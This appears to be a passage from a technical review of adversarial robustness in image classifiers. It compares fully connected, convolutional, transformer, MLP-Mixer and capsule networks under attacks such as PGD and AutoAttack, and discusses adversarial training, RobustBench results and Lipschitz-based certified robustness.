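Kunhardt and colleagues trained their fully connected network, LeNet and ResNet50 on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on blended images, each an equal mix of a digit and a photograph. For the blended images, they trained separate networks to name the digit or the object. Their score, the area under the accuracy curve relative to clean accuracy, covers ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 and has a maximum of 1. These are the averages over 20 fully trained networks of each kind:

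| Images and task | Fully connected | LeNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.313 | 0.521 | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.139 |
| Blended images, name the digit | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| Blended images, name the object | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.084 |

The fully connected network has the lowest score in every row. On CIFAR-10, however, the scores mostly reflect accuracy at large budgets, because 0.3 is almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. A network whose accuracy fell linearly to zero at a budget of about 5/255 would get the fully connected network's score of 0.034. ResNet50's score is about four times as high, but a network with ResNet50's clean accuracy of about 80% would score about 0.13 by guessing at random on every perturbed image. Most of the difference could therefore come from correct random guesses on heavily perturbed images.

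ResNet50's score was also unstable. It rose from 0.076 after 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images to 0.139 after 125, while the standard deviation between runs grew tenfold. Gradient masking could cause such a late jump, because networks keep becoming more confident after they have fitted the training images. Over the same training, the fully connected network's score fell steadily, from 0.087 after one pass to 0.034 after 300.

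The MNIST row is more informative, since a budget of 0.3 still leaves most digits legible. It contradicts the MNIST results of Singla and colleagues, in which fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy than convolutional ones. The two groups used different attacks, which may explain the conflict. Kunhardt and colleagues used only FGSM, which may have found nearly the worst perturbation for the network with one hidden layer but missed it for the deeper ones. Singla and colleagues used PGD, and running PGD on Kunhardt and colleagues' networks would test this explanation.

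These networks also differ in depth, and one theory suggests why that could matter. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) attribute adversarial vulnerability to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. They prove an upper limit on the robustness of accurate linear and quadratic classifiers, whatever the training method. In their example, the images in one class show a vertical line and those in the other show a horizontal line, with every possible position included. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the first class and darker by *a* in the second.

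No linear classifier can detect the direction of the line, so it has to use the brightness. The best one that labels every image correctly has its boundary at an ℓ2 distance of √d · *a* from the images, which is 0.028 for a 28 × 28 image with *a* = 0.001. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction, at least for images of 2 × 2 pixels, the case Fawzi and colleagues solved, so an attacker has to change the line visibly. This example also adds to the argument about shift invariance. The linear classifier has no built-in invariance, but it still measures average brightness because the training images contain the lines in every position.

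If extra depth gives a network useful flexibility, a fully connected network with a single hidden layer has a disadvantage unrelated to convolution. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes some evidence against this. Tabacof and a colleague ran experiments on MNIST and ImageNet and argued that a weak, shallow classifier is as easy to fool as a strong, deep one.

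Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, matched the networks' numbers of weights more closely in a small experiment. They trained three networks on two images of 224 × 224 pixels, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. They then attacked the networks with DDN and Carlini–Wagner (C&W), which both search for the smallest adversarial change in ℓ2 norm.

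| Network | Weights | Length found by C&W | Length found by DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 4.59 million | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Fully connected | 4.82 million | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Vision transformer | 4.88 million | 27.8 | 60.0 |

The length of any successful change is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary, so the shorter length in each row is the better estimate. By this estimate, the fully connected network needed a change twice as long as the convolutional network did, and the transformer needed one only 11% longer than the fully connected network did. In the DDN column alone, the transformer appears more than twice as robust as the fully connected network.

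The perturbations fit the explanation from shift invariance. Those for the convolutional network had stripes all over the image, while those for the fully connected network had mainly one stripe in the centre. But the fully connected network again had the easier problem, since it never had to recognise a stripe outside the centre. Benz and colleagues call the link vague and leave it to further work.

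### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer

Most comparisons of large networks leave out fully connected designs because they classify photographs poorly. The closest design with competitive accuracy is MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches and alternates two kinds of fully connected layer. One mixes the values within each patch, using the same weights for every patch, and the other mixes information between patches. Vision transformers replace the second kind with attention, a learned weighting of the patches. Both designs at first process all patches with the same weights, so they keep some of the weight sharing of a convolutional network.

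Benz and colleagues tested published models of these types on a set of ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition. They ran 20 iterations of PGD and reported the share of images that each model got wrong. Converted to accuracy, with ℓ∞ budgets in 8-bit steps, their results for seven of the ten models are:

| Model | Training data | Clean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
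| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 90.7% | 77.4% | 36.4% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.6% | 70.8% | 31.7% | 12.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (larger transformer) | ImageNet | 79.2% | 55.1% | 23.0% | 9.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet | 86.2% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 18.0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Mixer-L/16 (larger Mixer) | ImageNet | 80.0% | 58.9% | 32.7% | 19.6% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
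| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 93.0% | 64.2% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs with hashtags, then ImageNet | 96.3% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 0.3 steps, all the transformers and Mixers were more accurate than the ResNets, even those with lower clean accuracy. At three steps, every model classified fewer than 1% of the images correctly.

At a budget of 0.1 steps, some of the transformers and Mixers did worse than ResNet-50, which Benz and colleagues describe as a reversal. The reversal comes from counting images that a model misclassifies even without an attack. Mixer-L/16's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 58.9% (21 points), and ResNet-50's fell from 93.0% to 64.2% (29 points), so ResNet-50 was the more sensitive of the two at this budget as well when measured by lost accuracy.

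The extra training data does not seem to explain the gap. It raised ViT-B/16's accuracy at 0.3 steps by about five points but lowered ResNet-50's by about four. Size alone is also an unlikely cause, because the larger transformer trained only on ImageNet was less accurate than the smaller one at 0.3 steps. The training method could still be a cause, because different groups trained the models with different recipes. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out every other factor is nearly impossible with published models.

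The gap is also smaller in the ℓ2 norm. C&W and DeepFool both search for the smallest change that alters the label. The smaller of their two average distances is 0.308 for the ViT-B/16 and 0.287 for the ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet alone, and 0.261 for the larger transformer. If these averages count already misclassified images as distance zero, they understate the distances for the transformers, which have lower clean accuracy. Even so, an advantage that depends this much on the norm does not amount to general resistance to attack.

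Weak attacks exaggerated the differences between models. Under FGSM at three steps, ViT-L/16, pretrained on the larger ImageNet, kept 32.7% accuracy, Mixer-L/16 kept 32.6% and ResNet-50 kept 6.1%. PGD with the same budget reduced all three to below 1%, so the FGSM results are not evidence that the two newer designs offer real protection. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.98 for the pretrained ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. C&W needed changes of only 0.47 and 0.37, so most of the gap under the Boundary Attack reflects how well that attack works on each model.

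Perturbations rarely transferred from ResNets to transformers. With a budget of 16 steps, perturbations made for ResNet-50 caused ResNet-18 to misclassify 80.6% of images, but ViT-B/16 only 17.7%, about eight percentage points above its error rate on clean images. In the other direction, perturbations made for ViT-B/16 caused ResNet-50 to misclassify 31.7%. This suggests that the two designs rely on partly different fragile features, which is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account. The limited transfer also makes attacks harder for someone who doesn't know the architecture, although the transformer is no safer from someone who does.

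Benz and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer was extremely vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a model on many different images. Tsuzuku and Sato had found that a small fully connected network was mostly insensitive to one family of these perturbations, waves of a single frequency. The networks, images and perturbations all differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to argue that replacing convolutions with fully connected layers protects against universal attacks.

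### How much of the gap remains in a fairer comparison

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million weights with a transformer of about 86 million, trained on different data and for different lengths of time. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a smaller transformer of about 22 million weights. They trained both networks for 100 passes through ImageNet, without other data, and the two reached almost the same accuracy on clean images.

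| Accuracy | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Under AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| Under AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

The smaller budget is about a quarter of an 8-bit step. At that budget, the transformer led by 4.3 points. In the previous experiment, the gap between the ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 was 18 points at a budget of 0.3 steps. The reduction may be partly due to different images and a stronger attack, so the difference between the two gaps does not measure the effect of the fairer setup alone.

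The remaining 4.3 points may not come from attention, because the networks still had different optimisers and activation functions, and only DeiT-S trained on strongly altered images. Bai and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way with the transformer's recipe. Their claim that the two designs are equally robust to small perturbations is based on adversarially trained versions.

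They did test the recipe under standard training with a different attack, which pastes four textured patches over as much as a tenth of the image. The perturbation is visible, so the results do not measure robustness to small changes, but only the training images differ between the ResNet-50 rows:

| Network | Alterations to the training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
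| ResNet-50 | None | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Random distortions | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Blending two images | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Pasting part of one image into another | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Distortions and pasting | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| DeiT-S | All three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

With the default recipes, the transformer led by 28 points. Pasting alone closed the gap, which makes sense because it trains the network to recognise partly covered objects. Comparing only the first and last rows would have made an effect of the training images look like an effect of the architecture.

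Later work has not established a general advantage for transformers. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Mo and colleagues, who found that transformers trained in the standard way do not necessarily resist attacks better than convolutional networks. It also cites a 2024 method by Dingeto and Kim that makes transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but the method adds a regularisation term, so the training differs as well as the architecture. Comparisons involving newer designs still often use unequal training recipes. Three of the four adversarially trained models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-L and two transformers, trained for 300 passes with strong augmentation. The fourth, the older ResNet-101, had a shorter schedule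 and a different optimiser.

### Capsule networks

Capsule networks keep convolutions in their early layers but group the units in later layers into vectors called capsules. A capsule's length represents the probability that a certain object is present, and its direction represents properties such as the object's position. Each capsule predicts the output of every capsule in the next layer, and a repeated calculation called routing gives more weight to predictions that agree. In 2018, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst reported that a capsule network resisted attacks better than an ordinary convolutional network, and Hahn and colleagues reported a similar result in 2019.

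Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the designs on four datasets. Clean accuracy differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point on each, which removes one common confound. Each cell shows the average ℓ2 length of successful perturbations, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network:

| Data | DeepFool | C&W, random target class | Boundary Attack |
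|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.07 / 2.02 | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 |
| SVHN | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 |

They conclude that capsule networks are as easy to fool as convolutional ones. Their results directly support this only on CIFAR-10, where all three attacks fooled the capsule network with a smaller change than the convolutional network required. On the other datasets, the smallest change found by any of the attacks was larger for the capsule network, for example 0.60 compared with 0.41 on SVHN.

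The attack results give reason to doubt that advantage, though. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label, so C&W with a random target should need larger changes than DeepFool. It did for the convolutional network on all four datasets. For the capsule network, C&W found smaller changes than DeepFool on three of the four, so DeepFool must have missed many smaller changes there. A strong attack that accepted any wrong label might have reduced or eliminated the advantage.

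Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, designed an attack for capsule networks. They suspected that routing obscures the gradients, so their attack skips it and works on the average of the votes. They compared a ResNet-18 with a capsule network built on a ResNet-18, using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 (about 12/255) on SVHN.

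| Data | ResNet-18, PGD | Capsule network, PGD | Capsule network, PGD on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| SVHN | 0.06% | 34.8% | 8.1% |

Attacking the capsule network's votes removed about three quarters of its apparent robustness. It still did slightly better than ResNet-18, but it has more weights, and Gu and colleagues expected better attacks to lower its accuracy further. They thought it was too early to call capsule networks more robust.

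*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) examines kinds of robustness other than adversarial robustness, such as recognising digits that have been moved, rotated or stretched. On that test, a capsule network was right 79% of the time and a simple convolutional network with global average pooling 94.1%. The paper leaves the question of adversarial robustness open because new attacks and defences kept changing the results. Although pooling may bring adversarial examples closer, the paper's finding indicates that it also helps with ordinary changes in position.

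### Accuracy at the usual budgets

None of the architectures trained in the ordinary way in these comparisons keeps useful accuracy on photographs at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. The best result under the strongest attack tried is the capsule network's 4.8% on CIFAR-10, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S to zero at 4/255. Digits are a partial exception, since Kunhardt and colleagues' two convolutional designs kept, on average, more than half of their clean accuracy across budgets from 0 to 0.3, but only under FGSM.

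The comparisons also provide little evidence that architecture alone causes the differences at smaller perturbation budgets. Singla and colleagues' padding experiment, in which every network had the same number of weights, came closer to isolating the effect of architecture than any of the studies below.

| Study | Models | Attack | Budget | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubuk and colleagues | Linear, fully connected, convolutional | FGSM, PGD | Small ℓ∞, below 0.2/255 on ImageNet | Error roughly proportional to budget in all | Shared exponent does not rank models |
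| Kunhardt and colleagues | Fully connected, LeNet, ResNet50 | FGSM | ℓ∞, 0 to 0.3 | Fully connected lowest on all four tasks | Weak attack, different depths |
| Benz and colleagues, stripes | Fully connected, convolutional, transformer | C&W, DDN | Shortest ℓ2 change | 25.1, 12.6 and 27.8 | Only two images, fixed position |
| Benz and colleagues, photographs | Transformers, Mixers, ResNets | PGD | ℓ∞, 0.3/255 | 23–40% for transformers and Mixers, 6–14% for ResNets | Training recipe, size |
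| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 0.001 | 22.1% and 17.8% | Optimiser, augmentation, activation function |
| Michels and colleagues | Capsule, convolutional | DeepFool, C&W, Boundary | Shortest ℓ2 change | Mixed, varies by dataset and attack | DeepFool works badly on capsules |
| Gu and colleagues | Capsule, ResNet-18 | PGD, also on the votes | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 4.8% and 0% on CIFAR-10 | Extra weights, possibly masked gradients |

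## What adversarial training adds, and what architecture adds to it

Under AutoAttack, the best adversarially trained networks keep 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet, at perturbation budgets that reduce the accuracy of networks with standard training to almost zero. Architecture also affects the robustness of adversarially trained networks, but much less than adversarial training does, and convolution accounts for only part of architecture's effect.

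### One training step

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss,

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In each step, PGD perturbs a batch of training images to increase the loss under the current weights, often over seven or ten iterations. The optimiser then holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights.

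Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify treating the perturbations as fixed, even though a change in the weights also changes the worst perturbation. For a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found in their experiments that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

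A two-input linear classifier shows what changes. Its weights are (1, 4), the training example is (1, 0.1) with the correct label +1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2. The second input value is fragile, because the attacker can reverse its sign. The worst perturbation lowers both values by 0.2, giving (0.8, −0.1), and the score drops from 1.4 to 0.4. With the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, one step of each kind of training gives:

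| Training | Example in the step | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 0.1) | (1.198, 4.020) |
| Adversarial | (0.8, −0.1) | (1.321, 3.960) |

Standard training increases the weight on the fragile value, and adversarial training reduces it. This step does not depend on whether the weights belong to a convolution.

### Early results on digits

Adversarial training had one of its earliest successes on a network without convolutions, a maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean MNIST digits and digits perturbed by FGSM. They gave it 1,600 units per layer instead of 240 because the smaller network could not fit the perturbed training digits. Error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from choosing the direction of the perturbation.

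The 17.9% figure is too low. In the paper's transfer test, perturbations made for the original network caused the adversarially trained one to misclassify 19.6% of the digits. An attack made for the adversarially trained network should cause at least as many errors as one made for another network, so FGSM must have missed some perturbations within the budget.

Training against a one-step attack such as FGSM makes that attack likely to miss harmful perturbations. The network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface so that a single gradient step lands on a harmless point, while harmful points remain elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets had no robustness to PGD. With small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable training attack.

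Newer one-step methods add safeguards against this but can still fail. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise first, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, the N-FGSM network kept 22.7% accuracy and the PGD network 23.8% at the smallest of four perturbation budgets. At the largest, the N-FGSM network kept none and the PGD network 4.1%.

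Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard training attack. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST, their PGD-trained convolutional network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, 100 iterations of PGD from 20 starting points. The same architecture with standard training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

Under FGSM, this convolutional network misclassified only 4.4% of digits, even though the attack was allowed larger perturbations than the 0.25 used against the maxout network. The difference in their error rates cannot be attributed to the convolutions, because the convolutional network was trained against PGD and the maxout network against FGSM.

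Mądry and colleagues also found that adversarial training needs larger networks. They started with a network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled all three sizes. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every digit the same label. A boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Because the filters and the fully connected units increased together, the experiment does not show which of them provided the useful capacity.

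### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of trained models, uses AutoAttack to compare defences under fixed budgets. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 of its adversarially trained models, the newest of which date from 2024. The leading models are:

| Data | Budget | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
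| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

A WideResNet is a ResNet with more filters per layer, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and how much wider it is. Swin-L is a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image and shifts those windows between layers. A convolutional design therefore leads on small photographs and a transformer on large ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks different models first on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they use the same two architectures.

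All four records come from networks that were modified after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a filter before each activation function in networks that were already adversarially trained. If a feature's value is close to its training-set average, the filter replaces it with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet.

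These gains may be overstated, because the filter's gradient is zero wherever it replaces a feature. Similar plateaus made k-Winners-Take-All appear more robust than it was. AutoAttack reduces this risk by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, but an attack that smooths the filter would be a more convincing test. The figures from before the modification are more reliable.

At the same ℓ∞ budgets, the accuracy of ResNets with standard training falls to zero on ImageNet and below chance on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture under standard training has not come close to closing a gap this large.

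Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust model with a published result for the same architecture under standard training. Where an exact match existed, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points for the ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The published results come from different training recipes, so the comparison is imperfect.

Extra data explains much of the progress on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached about 74% robust accuracy with a large WideResNet and 300 million synthetic images from generative models. Amini and colleagues appear to have modified this network. The previous records were 70.69%, for a WideResNet trained with synthetic images, and 71.07%, for a version with an improved architecture.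 The architectural change added 0.4 points, while more data, a larger network and more efficient training together added about three. On ImageNet, extra data matters less to the ranking, because 29 of the 30 models in Bunzel's review use none.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula for the loss as a function of network size, dataset size and image quality. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, human accuracy on the perturbed images also levelled off near 90%, because some of the images no longer looked like their original class. A perturbation within the 8/255 budget can therefore change an image's true class when the attacked network is robust, contrary to the usual assumption. They estimated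 that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best model used just over 10²¹.

### Convolution and attention with the same training

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) varies the architecture and the training recipe separately, and compares three designs. The vision transformer, ViT, uses 16 × 16 patches and keeps a constant resolution. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reduces the resolution in stages. Isotropic ConvNeXt has the same patches and constant resolution as ViT, but uses convolutions in place of attention.

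They also used a convolutional stem, a short stack of overlapping convolutions that reduces the resolution gradually, instead of cutting the image into separate patches. The basic recipe trained networks from random weights for 50 passes through ImageNet. The full recipe started from a network with standard training, altered the training images heavily and lasted 300 passes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. All the networks were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, so the last column tests robustness to a kind of attack not used in training.

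| Network | ℓ∞, basic recipe | ℓ∞, full recipe | ℓ2 budget of 2, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 49.5% | 48.4% |

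The comparison of ViT-S with Isotropic ConvNeXt-S comes closest to isolating the effect of convolution, and it shows almost no difference. Replacing attention with convolutions changed ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.1 points under the basic recipe and 0.2 under the full one. With a convolutional stem, the version with attention did better. ConvNeXt-T's lead over both therefore probably comes from its smaller patches, its gradual reduction in resolution or its additional weights (28.6 million versus about 22 million), rather than from convolution itself.

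Convolutions did help at the start of the network. The convolutional stem raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of ViT-S by 2.6 points under the basic recipe and by 4.1 under the full one. Under the full recipe, it also raised accuracy against the unseen ℓ2 attack by 10 to 13 points for all three designs. The stem also adds layers and nonlinear functions, so the overlapping filters may not account for the whole gain. Singh and colleagues leave open why it helps so much against unseen attacks.

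The training recipe mattered more than any of these choices. The full recipe improved every network by 11 to 14 points, while the best and worst architectures trained with it are 5.5 points apart. Comparing a ConvNeXt trained with the full recipe to a transformer trained with the basic one would make convolution appear to have a large advantage.

Larger networks show the same pattern. With convolutional stems and 250 passes of adversarial training, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and ViT-B reached 54.7%. Under the ℓ2 attack, ViT-B reached 56.3% and ConvNeXt-B 49.1%. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither ViT nor ConvNeXt is clearly better. In a concurrent study, the transformer Swin-B reached 56.2% in the ℓ∞ norm and an ordinary ConvNeXt-B reached 55.8%.

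### Depth, overlap and larger feature maps

Design changes within convolutional networks can matter as much as the choice between convolution and attention. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, adversarially trained many variants of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with about 26 million weights each. They summarised a network's shape by dividing the width of each stage (its number of channels) by its depth (its number of blocks), and averaging the results over all stages but the last. For ResNet-50 this gives

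(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32.

The most robust networks had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so they were deeper and narrower than ResNet-50. Halving every width and doubling every depth would lower ResNet-50's ratio from 32 to 8. Adversarial training became unstable at ratios close to zero.

They also tested how the first layer should divide up the image by placing its 4 × 4 filters at different intervals. The table gives the accuracy for each interval under ten iterations of PGD at 4/255.

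| Interval between filters, in pixels | 4 (no overlap) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 31.7% | 32.4% | 32.8% | 33.2% |

More overlap gave higher robust accuracy, consistent with the benefit of convolutional stems. A shorter interval also makes the network evaluate each filter at more positions, so overlap was not the only change.

Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape, raised ResNet-50 from 30.6% to 34.1%, a larger gain than any of the changes to the first layer gave. A fully connected network could also use SiLU. With all their changes combined, Peng and colleagues improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 4 to 9 points on ImageNet and by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

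Pooling behaves differently under adversarial training than one might expect from the experiments of Singla and colleagues. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, argue for larger feature maps before the final average pooling. They changed one stride in ResNet18 from 2 to 1, which made the last maps on CIFAR-10 8 × 8 instead of 4 × 4. This adds computation but no weights. For the results below, they trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack.

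| Final pooling | Last feature maps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 × 4 | 82.6% | 53.5% |
| Average | 8 × 8 | 84.1% | 55.4% |
| Maximum | 4 × 4 | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| Maximum | 8 × 8 | 81.1% | 52.9% |

With average pooling, accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, from 49.7% to 51.2%. Enlarging the feature maps further by changing another stride lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

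The theory behind the change is weaker than the measurements. Suppose a perturbation changes the H × W entries of a feature map independently, each with mean zero and within a range of width r. The probability that their average changes by at least γ is then at most

2 · exp(−2HWγ²/r²).

If each entry changes by between −0.5 and 0.5 and γ is 0.25, the bound is 27% for a 4 × 4 map and 0.07% for an 8 × 8 map. But the result concerns random noise, whereas an attacker wants the changes to point the same way. If every entry rises by 0.5, the average also rises by 0.5, regardless of the map's size. Xu and colleagues concede that real networks rarely meet the independence condition. The improvement may instead come from greater capacity, since clean accuracy rose too.

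### Whether convolution helps by needing fewer examples

A convolutional network that learns a pattern in one position can recognise it in any position, while a fully connected network has to learn it again for each one. If robust classification takes more examples to learn than ordinary classification, as the gains from synthetic images suggest, learning each pattern only once could give convolutional networks an advantage under adversarial training. The advantage should then be large on small datasets and shrink as the data grow.

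Transformers offer an indirect test because their architecture is less specialized for images than that of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' small transformer, ViT-tiny, kept 34.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.5% for ResNet18. Its accuracy on clean images was also much lower, at 67.0% compared with 82.6%, which suggests that it had too few examples to learn even the ordinary task. The two networks also differ in size, so a shortage of data may not fully explain the results.

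The gap nearly disappears when the networks are pretrained on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially trained ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. XCiT-S, which combines attention with some convolutions, reached 56.1% accuracy, and ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 56.0%. Their larger versions reached 57.6% and 58.2%, respectively. The hypothesis predicts this result, although the attack and the models differ from those in the experiment with ViT-tiny.

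None of these experiments includes a fully connected network, so they do not test whether a shortage of training examples explains the gap between fully connected and convolutional networks. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network trained on 60,000 digits, which take far less data to learn than photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues had enough synthetic images for such a test but trained only WideResNets. Adversarially training fully connected networks on increasing numbers of those images would show whether the gap narrows. If it stayed constant up to 100 million images, a shortage of examples could not be the main reason for it.

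### Guarantees from a small Lipschitz constant

AutoAttack can show that a network fails, but it cannot prove that no perturbation within the budget would succeed. Such a proof, called a certificate, requires a limit on how much a perturbation can change the network's scores. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives such a limit, but for ordinary networks like AlexNet it is far too large to be useful. Engineers can instead keep each layer's constant at or below 1 during training, so the product is also at most 1.

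The certified radius is the margin m between the top two scores divided by the Lipschitz constant of their difference. If the whole list of scores has constant L in the ℓ2 norm, the difference has a constant of at most √2 · L, because one score can fall while the other rises by the same amount. The label therefore cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 2.1 and 1.4, m is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.495. No known or future attack within that distance can change the label. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not enlarge the radius, because L would grow by the same factor.

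A certificate in one norm can be weak in another. An ℓ∞ change of ε to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 55.4ε. An ℓ2 radius of 0.495 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.0089, or about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Certifying the usual eight steps this way would require the top two scores to differ by about 2.5.

The simplest way to constrain a linear layer is to divide its weights by its largest singular value. For the filter (1, 2, −1) on a circular signal of four values, the largest singular value is 2.83. Dividing by it gives a filter of roughly (0.35, 0.71, −0.35), which never increases the length of a change to the input. The same method works for a fully connected layer with the matrix rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its singular values are 6.71 and 2.24, and dividing every entry by 6.71 reduces them to 1 and 0.33.

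The proof of the certificate uses only L and m, so it holds whether or not the matrices have the zeros and repeated entries of a convolution. The guarantee therefore comes from the constraint and is equally available to fully connected networks. Convolution has a practical advantage because the Fourier method finds its singular values with little computation.

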